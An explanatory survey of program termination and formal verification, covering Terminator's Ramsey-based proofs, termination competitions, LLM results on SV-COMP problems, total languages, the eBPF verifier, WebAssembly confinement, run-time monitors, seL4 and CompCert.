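SLAM checks safety properties, whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Termination is not a safety property, and it is harder to decide because the presence of an error is semi-decidable, while neither halting on every input nor running forever on some input is.

Drivers need this property because a driver that never returns control to Windows can make the computer unresponsive. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko introduced Terminator in 2006 in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, which gives an example from the Windows driver for serial ports. A loop asks another driver for data until it has received enough. If the other driver reports success but delivers zero bytes, the loop makes no progress and can continue for ever. A test would reveal this only if the other driver misbehaved this way during the test.

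Terminator's developers later restated the termination problem so that a tool may also answer "unknown". An answer of "terminates" or "does not terminate" must always be correct, and the practical goal is to make "unknown" rare.

### Why one ranking function is hard to find

The classic method, which goes back to Turing's 1949 talk, requires one ranking function that falls at every step. Even small loops can make such a function hard to find:

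```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    if input() = 1 then
        x := x − 1; y := input()
    else
        y := y − 1
```

On each pass, the user either lowers x by 1 and sets y to any whole number, or lowers y by 1. The loop always ends because the first branch can run at most x times, and y can decrease only finitely many times between those runs.

No ranking function with non-negative integer values can prove this. Suppose f were one, and let k be its value when x = 2 and y = 1. The user can choose the first branch and set y to k + 1, which makes x = 1 and f at most k − 1. The user can then lower y for k + 1 more passes, and f would fall below zero because it must decrease on every pass.

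The pair (x, y) does decrease on every pass through the loop when pairs are compared using Floyd's method, with x first. But someone has to find the right variable order, which becomes difficult in a large program with many loops.

### The Podelski–Rybalchenko rule

In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko published a rule that avoids the search for an order. It uses two definitions:

- A relation T between states is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence s₁, s₂, s₃, … in which T holds between each state and the next.
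- The transitive closure of a program's steps, written R⁺, contains every pair (s, t) such that a run can reach s and then get from s to t in one or more steps.

A program terminates if every pair in R⁺ belongs to at least one of finitely many well-founded relations T₁, …, Tₙ.

For the loop above, two relations between earlier and later states at the loop head are enough. T₁ holds if x was positive and is now lower, and T₂ holds if y was positive and is now lower. Both are well-founded because a positive whole number cannot keep falling forever and stay positive. If a sequence of one or more passes includes the first branch, x is lower at the end, because nothing raises x. Otherwise, the sequence only lowers y. Every pair of earlier and later states therefore belongs to T₁ or T₂, which proves that the loop terminates without requiring a lexicographic order on x and y.

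Checking single passes is not enough. Suppose the second branch also sets x to any value. Each pass still lowers x or y, but the user can go from (2, 2) to (1, 3) by lowering x and setting y to 3, and then back to (2, 2) by lowering y and setting x to 2. The loop can therefore run forever. Comparing the states before the first pass and after the second reveals the problem, because neither variable is lower.

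Ramsey's theorem explains why the rule works. In one version, if we colour every pair of natural numbers with one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Suppose a program that satisfies the rule had an infinite run of states s₁, s₂, s₃, …. For all i < j, the pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) is in R⁺, so at least one of the relations contains it. We colour the pair (i, j) with the number of one such relation. By Ramsey's theorem, the run has an infinite subsequence in which the same relation Tₖ holds between each state and the next. But Tₖ is well-founded, so no such subsequence exists. In our loop, it would be an infinite sequence of states in which x always falls or y always falls.

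Gasarch (2011), in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices*, points out that proofs of this kind do not need the full strength of Ramsey's theorem. If x falls from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, it also falls from the first to the third, and a weaker version of the theorem covers colourings with this property.

The number of relations must be finite. A relation that contains a single pair of different states is always well-founded, so infinitely many relations could cover the steps of a program that counts upwards forever. A finite-state program has only finitely many such pairs. Cook and colleagues observe that the rule then reduces to ordinary model checking, since the program terminates if no run visits the same state twice.

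### How Terminator finds a proof

Terminator starts with no relations and adds them as it needs them. On our loop, it could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the current relations cover R⁺. There are none yet, so the check fails and returns a path, say one pass through the first branch.
2. Look for a ranking function for this path alone. If the program only ever repeated this path, x would fall each time, so Terminator adds "x falls".
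3. Check again. The new counterexample is a pass through the second branch, where x stays the same. Terminator finds the ranking function y and adds "y falls".
4. Check again. Every stretch of passes now lowers x or y, so the proof is complete.

Finding a ranking function for one path is comparatively easy, because a path has no branches. The check is the hard part, and Terminator converts it into a question that a tool like SLAM can handle. It adds code that may, at any one visit to the loop head, save the current values of x and y:

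```
saved := false
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    if saved and not (x < x0 or y < y0) then error
    if not saved and input() = 1 then
        x0 := x; y0 := y; saved := true
    ... the original body ...
```

Since the input decides when to save, the error is unreachable only if x or y has decreased over every possible stretch of execution. This turns a question about infinite runs into one about reaching an error, which is still undecidable, so the check may never finish. Terminator can also fail to find a ranking function for a path, and then it reports that path as a possible endless loop.

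Terminator can add a well-founded relation that the proof does not need with little harm, because the other relations still cover the same pairs. If the proof relied on a single ranking function, a wrong guess would have to be replaced.

### The driver experiments of 2006

Cook and colleagues ran Terminator on the 23 Windows drivers that Microsoft used to test SDV. The drivers had between 1,000 and 35,000 lines each. Twenty took between 5 seconds and 70 minutes each to analyze, but the other three took between 32 and 44 hours each.

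Terminator reported 73 possible endless loops. Windows developers confirmed 8 of them as bugs, including the one in the serial-port driver, for which Terminator produced a path of 2,531 steps. The other 65 were false alarms. Under the later restatement, these reports would have to count as "unknown" rather than "does not terminate".

Terminator's 11% share of real bugs is far below SDV's 90%, but that figure excludes its successful proofs. The drivers contained 672 points, such as loop heads, where Terminator needed a termination argument. Each report concerns one such point, so Terminator found a proof for at least 599 of them, or 89%. It raised no reports for seven drivers.

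Most of Terminator's false alarms came from loops that walk through a linked list. Such a loop ends because the rest of the list gets shorter, but no variable in the program holds that length, so Terminator had no number to use in a ranking function. Other false alarms came from bitwise operations, which Terminator treated imprecisely. Driver developers could usually recognise both kinds easily.

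### The Collatz loop

A loop can be much shorter than any of these drivers and still defeat every known method:

```
while n > 1 do
    if n is even then n := n / 2
    else n := 3 × n + 1
```

Starting from 6, n becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every starting value. Computers have confirmed this for all values up to at least 2^68, but nobody has proved it in general.

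Terminator's method runs into difficulty early. An even step reduces n, but an odd step followed by an even one turns n into (3n + 1)/2, which is larger. This path cannot repeat forever either, because each pass turns n + 1 into 3(n + 1)/2, which has one fewer factor of 2. The number of factors of 2 in n + 1 is therefore a ranking function for the path, but it is not linear, and Terminator looks only for linear ones. Even a tool that found it would still have to handle longer paths that mix odd and even steps in other ways.

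If the conjecture is true, the number of steps until n reaches 1 is a ranking function for the whole loop. This does not help with a proof, because showing that the number of steps is always finite is the original problem. Gasarch notes that the converse of the Podelski–Rybalchenko rule also holds, so every terminating program has suitable relations, though they may be contrived.

### Termination competitions

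Researchers compare termination provers in an annual competition, which has included C programs since 2014, according to the Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*. Frohn (2026) presented the latest results in July in *termCOMP '26*. A combination of AProVE, KoAT and LoAT won the C category by 12 points. T2, a descendant of Terminator, won the category for programs reduced to jumps and integer operations, with the top four tools within 25 points of each other.

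Progress on the established problems has become slow. There was one new proof in the C category and five in T2's category, and there was no progress in four of the 13 categories. The exception was a category for systems that rewrite strings of symbols, where the tool MnM found 131 new proofs, all for problems that one person had submitted the year before.

The results also show that tools are not always correct. AProVE produced a faulty termination proof in one category, and in T2's category, VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting results that nobody could resolve. Some tools therefore output certificates that a separate program checks.

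SV-COMP (2026), a broader competition for software verifiers, has its own termination category for C programs. PROTON won it, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. PROTON searches for a proof that a program runs forever and, if it finds none, may fall back on tests that show termination is very likely but do not prove it.

### Language models and termination

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave large language models the 2,328 termination problems from the previous year's SV-COMP. They used the competition's scoring, which rewards caution:

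| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" without one, or "unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A witness is a description of an infinite run that another tool can check. With these scores, answering "terminates" is better than answering "unknown" only if the chance of being right exceeds 32/34, or about 94%.

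The researchers had each model answer ten times and counted the result as "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. Under this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third, behind PROTON. The "unknown" option made a large difference for weaker models such as GPT-4o, which scored −5,145 with single answers and 546 with the vote.

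These scores do not make the models verifiers, because a correct "terminates" earned full points without a proof, and about two thirds of the programs did terminate. When GPT-5 correctly answered "does not terminate", only 41% of its witnesses were valid. Scores also fell as programs became longer. The models did better when the researchers asked for a simple condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition on 87% of first attempts.

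The comparison with the other tools is approximate, because the models ran on different hardware and outside the competition. The problems are public, so they might have been in the models' training data. Renaming the functions and variables did not affect performance, which is some evidence against memorisation. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones may produce more valid witnesses.

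It is safer to have the model propose a ranking function and have a sound conventional tool check it. An earlier system, LOOPY, prompts a model for loop invariants and ranking functions, then uses the verifier Frama-C to identify the valid ones. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) argues that models often struggle to generate ranking functions because their training data contains few of them. It presents RAINFALL, a system that it claims can prove termination for a broader class of loops.

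## Restricted languages: total languages, eBPF and WebAssembly

Terminator tries to prove that an existing program halts, and for some programs it finds no proof. A language designer can instead restrict the language so that every accepted program halts. David Turner, who designed the functional language Miranda, proposed this for teaching and general programming in the 1990s, and the proof languages Agda, Rocq and Lean work this way today. The Linux kernel puts even tighter limits on small programs that users load into it. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web browsers and elsewhere, accepts programs that may never halt but confines each one to its own memory.

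### Structural recursion

Functional programs repeat work through recursion. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed allowing a recursive call only on a part of the function's own argument. Addition is a simple example. Every natural number is either 0 or n + 1 for some smaller number n, so two equations are enough:

```
add 0 m = m
add (n + 1) m = (add n m) + 1
```

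The second equation calls `add` on n, which is a part of n + 1. Each call removes one "+ 1", so the first argument reaches 0 after finitely many calls. The same reasoning works for lists and trees, because they are finite too. A compiler can check this rule, called structural recursion, from the program text alone. Abel and Altenkirch (2002), in *A predicative analysis of structural recursion*, described such a checker for a small functional language and proved it correct.

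Turner needed two more rules. The first was that every built-in operation must return a result, so he defined 0/0 as 0. This removes division errors, but a program that divides by zero by mistake continues with a meaningless number. The second rule banned types whose values contain functions that take the same type as their argument, because a program could use such a type to apply a function to itself and loop without any visible recursion.

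To let total languages express programs that are supposed to run forever, such as operating systems, Turner distinguished finite data from "codata", which may be infinite. An endless stream of requests is codata. A function that produces codata may call itself endlessly, provided that it produces one more item before each call. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) develops the approach further.

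### What the rule rejects

Lean's *Recursive Definitions*, part of the language's manual, contains a pair of functions that list the numbers below n in descending order. In a simplified notation, they are:

```
countdown 0 = []
countdown (n + 1) = n :: countdown n

countdown' n = if n == 0 then [] else (n − 1) :: countdown' (n − 1)
```

Both give the same result and always halt. Lean accepts the first and rejects the second, because n − 1 is calculated and is not visibly a part of n in the text. Lean proves termination automatically if the programmer replaces the test `n == 0`, which computes true or false, with `n = 0`, which Lean treats as a logical statement.

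Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is a more important case. It computes the result for x and y by calling itself on y and the remainder of x divided by y. Coq's *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* (Coq is the former name of Rocq) explains that the structural check cannot accept this, because a remainder is not a part of either input. The programmer can instead supply a ranking function and a proof that it falls with every call, which the language checks. The second argument works as the ranking function because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor. As with loop invariants, finding the proof is the undecidable part, and the restriction on the language leaves that work to the programmer.

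Turner wanted to keep proofs out of a teaching language, so he rewrote the programs. Quicksort divides a list into smaller and larger items and sorts each group, but these groups are new lists rather than parts of the original. Treesort arranges the items in a search tree and then recurses on its subtrees, which are parts of the tree. Every version of Quicksort has a corresponding Treesort that makes exactly the same comparisons. A crude method also works for any program whose running time a programmer can bound in advance. The programmer adds a parameter that starts at the bound and falls by 1 with each call.

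Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already follow his rule, though he found Euclid's algorithm hard to express naturally. In principle the language loses very little because, by a result of Kurt Gödel, it can express every function that the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove to halt on every input.

Proof languages also need this restriction to keep their logic consistent. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and the statement it proves is the program's type. A function that only calls itself could have any type, so it would count as a proof of any statement, including 1 = 0. Programmers can still mark a function as "partial" and let it run for ever. Lean then compiles the function but hides its definition in proofs, so programmers can prove almost nothing about it.

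### No total language contains its own evaluator

An evaluator for a language takes the text of a program and an input, and returns what the program would output. McBride (2003), in *on termination*, a message to a mailing list for Haskell programmers, gives the standard proof that a total language L cannot express its own:

1. Represent the text of every program as a number, its code. Suppose that L contains an evaluator, so that eval(c, x) is the result of running the program with code c on input x.
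2. Define g(c) = 1 + eval(c, c). Since eval always halts, so does g, and L can express g if it can express eval.
3. Let k be the code of g. Then g(k) = 1 + eval(k, k) = 1 + g(k), which no number satisfies.

The same definition causes no contradiction in a general-purpose language, because g(k) never halts. In a total language, every call returns a number, so the contradiction holds and eval cannot be written in L. But the evaluator for L does halt on every input, so every total language of this kind leaves out some programs that always halt.

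A total language L cannot contain its own evaluator, but the practical loss is small. McBride notes that one can always build a larger total language that contains the evaluator for L, although the larger language lacks its own. According to Turner, programmers can still write a compiler for L in L, which matters far more in practice. They can also write an evaluator for L in L if it has a step budget, because it can stop and report that the budget has run out. Brown built one for Gödel's System T, a small total language, in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*.

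### The Brown–Palsberg self-interpreter

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, constructed a self-interpreter for F-omega, an extension of System F in which every program halts. Many researchers had thought the diagonal argument ruled out every kind of self-interpreter for a total language.

Brown and Palsberg changed how one program represents another. In McBride's argument, every code is a number, so the code c can serve both as a program and as that program's input. Brown and Palsberg instead gave each representation a type that depends on the type of the program it represents. The expression corresponding to eval(c, c) then need not pass the type checker, and step 2 fails without that expression. Their interpreter also does less than an ordinary one, because it only turns the representation of a program back into the program. McBride's evaluator starts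 from plain text and returns the final result.

In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition. He represents a program as a pair that includes the program's own value, so the "interpreter" only has to return that value. Bauer said that he had abused the definition, that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks, and that the field needs a definition that captures those properties.

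Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, considered interpreters closer to those programmers use. Such an interpreter receives a program as text, checks its types and returns either the result or an error message. All texts have the same type, so a program can receive its own code, and the diagonal argument works again. They also assume an operation that joins the codes of a function and its argument into one program. The results are consistent because they concern different kinds of interpreter.

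### Halting does not make other questions decidable

Every program in a total language eventually finishes, so a checker can run any of them without running forever. But Rice showed that questions about all of a program's outputs remain undecidable.

For example, let M be a program that takes no input, and let f(n) be 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. A total language can express f by structural recursion on n, yet f(n) is 0 for every n if and only if M never halts.

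Each run of f is easy to check, but n has infinitely many possible values. If n can be at most N, a checker can run f on all N + 1 inputs and compare the results with 0. This might fail for a general-purpose program, because one of the runs might never end. The method therefore needs both bounded inputs and a guarantee that every run halts. Together, these make every question about a program's results decidable.

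Trying every input may still take too long, since even a program with one 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

The bound must also cover any state the program stores. Suppose a server answers one-byte requests and keeps unlimited memory between them. At each request, it could run M for one more step and output an error message if M halts. Whether the server can ever output that message is undecidable, even though it answers each request quickly.

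### Holzmann's rules for critical software

Engineers can impose such bounds without inventing a language. Holzmann, in *The Power of 10* (2006), proposed ten rules for safety-critical code, written mostly with C in mind. He worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Three of the rules limit what a program can do:

- No function may call itself, directly or through other functions.
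- Every loop must have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily verify.
- The program may not request new memory after it has started up.

Holzmann expected the ban on recursion to surprise readers most. Without recursion, no function can call itself, directly or through other functions, so a tool can calculate how much stack memory the program needs. Suppose `main` uses 100 bytes and calls A, which uses 200, and B, which uses 50. If B also calls C, which uses 300, the program needs at most 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 bytes. If C could call B, adding up these sizes would not give a limit, because B and C could call each other repeatedly.

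The second rule is stricter than requiring that every loop ends. A loop that traverses a linked list needs an explicit maximum number of iterations, even if the programmer knows the list is finite. Some loops should run forever, such as the one that schedules a spacecraft's tasks. Holzmann reversed the rule for these loops, so a tool must be able to verify that they never end. Like Turner, he allowed endless processes but separated them from computations that have to finish.

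### How Linux checks eBPF programs

eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. Kernel code has access to the whole machine, so one bad memory access could crash it or expose any data on it. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a component called the verifier therefore has to accept it. The verifier tries to establish that the program halts and uses memory only as allowed. It does not examine whether a filter blocks the right traffic.

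The Linux kernel checks eBPF programs in two steps, according to its *eBPF verifier* documentation. The first step examines the possible jumps and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. The second step goes through every branch, one instruction at a time, until the program exits, according to a comment in the kernel source code.

The first step originally rejected every loop, and both texts still describe this rule. Since version 5.3 (2019), Linux has accepted loops from privileged users if the second step can follow them through every iteration. The verifier rejects a program if checking it requires processing more than a million instructions across all the paths it explores. A ten-instruction loop that runs a hundred times is well within this limit, but one that runs a million times exceeds it, even though it also halts. To save work, the verifier skips a path if it has already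 checked the same point in the program under conditions that cover the new ones.

The verifier has to track the possible values in each register, a small storage cell inside the processor, and in each slot of the program's stack. It describes a number in two ways:

- **Ranges.** It keeps a minimum and a maximum, as in the interval method. The blogger jwnhy, in *Pointers in BPF program*, lists separate bounds for the signed and unsigned readings of the same bits, and for the whole 64 bits and the lower 32.
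- **Known bits.** It also records which bits must be 0, which must be 1 and which are unknown. This can express, for example, that a number is a multiple of 4.

In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a program reads a byte from memory, and the verifier treats all eight bits as unknown. If the program sets the seventh bit from the right to 1, that bit becomes known. If it then adds 1, a carry may change any of the eight bits or set a ninth, so the verifier treats all nine as unknown.

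The verifier narrows a number's range when the program tests the number, as Astrée does. If the program uses the number as a position in a buffer, the verifier compares its range with the buffer's size.

These descriptions are too imprecise for the verifier to accept some safe programs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 15, and the program computes y := 15 − x and then reads position x + y of a 16-byte buffer. The position is always 15, but the verifier tracks x and y separately, so it calculates a range from 0 to 30 and rejects the program. The programmer can add a test that exits if x + y exceeds 15. The test never triggers, but it lets the verifier bound the sum. An optimising compiler may then remove the test as redundant, and the verifier rejects the program again.

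### Checking the verifier

If an error in the verifier makes it calculate too small a range of possible values, an attacker can write a program that passes the check and then reads or overwrites kernel memory. Researchers have repeatedly found such errors, especially in the rules for 32-bit operations and in the code that decides which paths to skip. Linux distributions have responded in part by letting only privileged users load eBPF programs by default.

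In 2023 Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues presented Agni, a tool that checks the verifier's range calculations. For each operation, such as addition, the verifier has C code that computes the new description from the old ones. Agni translates this code into logical formulas and has a solver look for a result that the new description does not cover. Registers have a fixed size, so whether such a result exists is decidable. The researchers checked 16 kernel versions, found errors in older ones and proved the range calculations sound in the newest, version 5.19. The proof does not cover the rest of the verifier.

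Hao Sun and Zhendong Su used testing to cover more of the eBPF verifier. Their method, described in 2024, generates eBPF programs and adds checks that compare the values in a real run with the ranges the verifier calculated. They found 15 previously unknown errors, including two that an attacker could exploit to gain control of the system.

The following year, they addressed the verifier's rejection of safe programs. When the verifier cannot establish a condition such as x + y ≤ 15, their prototype passes it to a solver outside the kernel, which searches for a proof. A small program inside the kernel then checks the proof, so the kernel does not have to trust the solver. The prototype accepted nearly four fifths of 512 programs that the standard verifier had wrongly rejected. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed the underlying idea, proof-carrying code, in 1996, and they too tried it on kernel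 packet filters.

### WebAssembly confines any program

WebAssembly restricts which memory a program can access as it runs, instead of determining in advance whether the program is safe. Compilers can translate C, Rust and many other languages into it, and loops and recursion are unrestricted. In the original design, each program has its own memory, a single array of bytes, and every address it uses is a position in this array. The runtime, the software that executes the program, must stop it if it tries to read or write beyond the end of the array.

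Testing every address separately would be slow, so many runtimes have the processor do it. An address in this design is the sum of two 32-bit numbers, so it is always within about 8 gigabytes of the start of the array. The runtime reserves that much address space and makes only the program's actual memory accessible. If the program tries to use any other address, the processor raises a fault and the runtime stops the program.

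The program must not be able to jump past these protections either. WebAssembly code can call only functions that the program declares or the runtime provides, and it cannot overwrite its own instructions or return addresses.

By Rice's theorem, it is undecidable whether a program will ever try to access memory outside its array. The runtime does not have to predict this, because it blocks any such attempt when it happens. No program it executes ever accesses memory outside its array, so this property is trivial for these programs in Rice's sense, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

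This guarantee is narrow. A C program that overflows a buffer can still corrupt its own data inside the array. A program may also run for ever unless the runtime imposes a time limit, and it can delete files if the runtime provides a function that does so. The guarantee also depends on the runtime being correct. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, fixed a compiler error that had allowed programs to read and write outside their memory.

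### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A WebAssembly runtime is a monitor, a mechanism that watches a program's actions and stops the program before it takes a forbidden one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the rules that such monitors can enforce. Its example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "has not read" and "has read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then stops the program at any attempt to send. The monitor never has to predict what the program will do, so undecidability does not prevent it from enforcing the rule.

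Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, the kind SLAM checks, whose violations show up after finitely many steps. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer might still come. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as an answer within a thousand steps, but it would stop programs that answer after two thousand. Similarly, a time limit ensures that every run ends, but it cuts off runs that would have finished with a useful result a moment later.

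Rules about secrecy raise a different problem. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and outputs 0. It may output 0 whatever the secret is, or it may be copying a secret that happens to be 0, and the run looks the same in both cases. *Enforceable Security Policies* explains that a rule against leaking the secret concerns the whole set of possible runs, so it can't be expressed as a test of each run on its own. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule here too, by blocking all output after the program reads the secret, but it would also stop the harmless program.

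Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can stop a program from sending a message, but it can only observe the passing of time. It therefore can't enforce a rule that requires an answer within three seconds, because it can't stop the clock or make the program answer. Schneider's theorem also assumes that a monitor can respond only by stopping the program. Monitors that can suppress single actions or insert new ones can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor can hold back a program's orders until the program pays for them, and then release them all at once.

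## Machine-checked proofs: seL4 and CompCert

A monitor can stop a program before it does something forbidden, but it cannot make the program do its job. Some software has to work correctly every time because so much else depends on it. If an operating system's kernel is faulty, no program that runs on it is safe, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program already proved correct. For a few such systems, most famously the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler, people have written full proofs of correctness and used a proof checker to check every step. These projects gave up automation, and the proofs took years of expert work.

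### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

The work of checking a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If a prover has ten options at each step, there are a trillion candidate proofs of twelve steps, the length of Hoare's proof for his division program, but checking any one of them takes only twelve tests.

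Undecidability makes the search even harder, because no algorithm can calculate how long a proof might have to be. In any reasonable logic, every true statement of the form "program p halts on input x" has a proof, if only one that lists the steps of the run. If an algorithm could calculate a maximum length for the shortest such proof, a machine could check every text up to that length. It would find a proof exactly when p halts on x, which would decide the halting problem.

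People therefore usually find long proofs with the help of a proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle. The user enters commands called tactics, each of which makes the assistant search for a small part of the proof. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain errors. But as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Coq records the complete proof that the tactics produce, and a small kernel checks it again. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic cannot make Coq accept a false theorem.

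### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, which lets a kernel run untrusted code by relying on the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one. The program's producer sends a proof of its safety along with the machine code. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed without run-time monitoring.

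The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the program, and the axioms that a proof may use. It also contains a procedure that calculates a "safety predicate" from any program's code. The predicate is a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that no run of the program breaks the policy's rules. The procedure works backwards through the code by substitution, as Hoare's assignment rule does.

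In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry has a tag at address r and a data word at address r + 8. The user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not 0. In a simplified notation, the program is:

```
data := memory[r + 8]
tag := memory[r]
data := data + 1
if tag ≠ 0 then memory[r + 8] := data
```

Its safety predicate is that the program may read addresses r and r + 8, and may write to r + 8 if the tag is not 0. The precondition guarantees exactly this, so the proof is short. The real program calculates the tag's address as r + 8 − 8, so the proof needs an extra step to show that this equals r. On a 64-bit processor, the two are equal only if r is a valid 64-bit number, so the precondition also states that it is.

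The kernel calculates the safety predicate itself from the code it receives. If an attacker changes the code, the predicate will normally change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof, and the new proof is valid, the new code is also safe. The kernel therefore doesn't need to check signatures or who wrote the program.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Their proof generator took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it ran without help, and the kernel's check took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C. The filters ran about ten times faster than ones written for the usual interpreter, which tests every memory access as it happens. On a busy network, a filter made up the time spent on checking in little more than a second.

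The filters contained no loops, which avoided the hardest part of the problem. For a program with loops, the producer also has to supply invariants. Since safety is undecidable, producers will be unable to find proofs for some safe programs. Necula and Lee point out that a producer can then add run-time tests to the program, which make it slower but easier to prove safe.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

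seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it performs only the most basic functions of an operating system. It divides up memory, switches between programs, passes messages and controls access rights, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed to be the first complete correctness proof for a general-purpose kernel. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the processor's own instructions in readable form.

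The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype in the functional language Haskell.
3. The C code is the program that runs.

Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, which means that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. Suppose the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the C code keeps a queue of ready programs and always picks the one with the highest priority. The C code refines the specification because the specification allows every choice the code makes.

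A refinement proof first defines when a detailed state corresponds to an abstract state. It then shows that if two states correspond, every step from the detailed state can be matched by a step from the abstract state so that the resulting states also correspond. By induction, every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows. Any property that Hoare logic can prove about the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code.

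The proof allows for user programs doing anything with the memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes or uses a null pointer, and that every kernel call terminates. The halting problem did not prevent this, because the team had to prove termination only for one kernel, which they had designed themselves.

People had to supply the invariants, as in Floyd–Hoare logic. There were more than 150, and establishing them took 80% of the effort in proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one. One invariant is that if a program holds the right to reply to another, the second program must be waiting for a reply. Such invariants link distant parts of memory, so the team had to show that no kernel operation violates them.

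The team also restricted the program to make the proof feasible. The C code contains no "goto" statements and never calls a function through a pointer. The kernel runs on a single processor and blocks interrupts most of the time, so the proof does not have to cover every way concurrent activities could interleave.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

Klein and colleagues wrote that "verification can never be absolute". In their 2009 proof of seL4, they assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the cache-management code and about 1,200 lines of kernel start-up code were correct.

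The team later removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code, and another that the kernel enforces its access rights. According to microkerneldude, a blog about seL4, the binary proof protects against a faulty or compromised compiler. It also removes the risk that the kernel and compiler developers interpreted the rules of C differently. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, still lists the correctness of about 600 lines of assembly code among its assumptions.

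The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is easier for people to examine because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Trustworthy Systems also warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

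### What the proof cost and what it found

seL4's design, prototype and C code took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. The whole proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years including its proof, about twice their estimate for developing one without a proof.

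If effort grew in proportion to size, verifying a million-line program would take about 1,300 person-years at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. Changes to seL4 suggest that the effort would probably grow faster than that. Adding a call that combined several existing calls took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. Adding a new kind of access right for replies changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel and took about a year of proof work, or 17% of the original effort.

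Before the team began to verify the C code, student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in it. The proof revealed 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the executable specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. For example, the hardware reports the value 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code tested for 0. Neither earlier effort was a systematic search for bugs, so thorough testing would presumably have found more than 16.

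### CompCert's theorem

CompCert translates a large subset of C into machine code for processors common in aircraft and other embedded systems. Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of it in Coq and proved there that it preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. In a plain formula, for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B:

If Compile(S) = C, and S has behaviour B, and B is not an error, then C has behaviour B.

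A behaviour includes everything the program reads and writes, and whether it halts, runs for ever or hits an error such as reading beyond the end of an array. The formula excludes errors because a compiler may remove them. If S divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and C then runs normally.

Leroy assumes that S and C are deterministic, so each has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. Therefore, if S is free of errors, C halts exactly when S does. The theorem guarantees this for all such programs without determining which of them halt. It also follows that if someone has proved that S meets a specification of its behaviour, C meets it too.

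No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. CompCert avoids this problem by constructing the compiled program from the source program in steps that Leroy and his colleagues have proved correct. The alternative is to use a validator, which compares the two programs after each compilation. A sound validator must sometimes reject a correct translation. The binary proof for seL4 also compares the programs after compilation, but it has to succeed for only one kernel.

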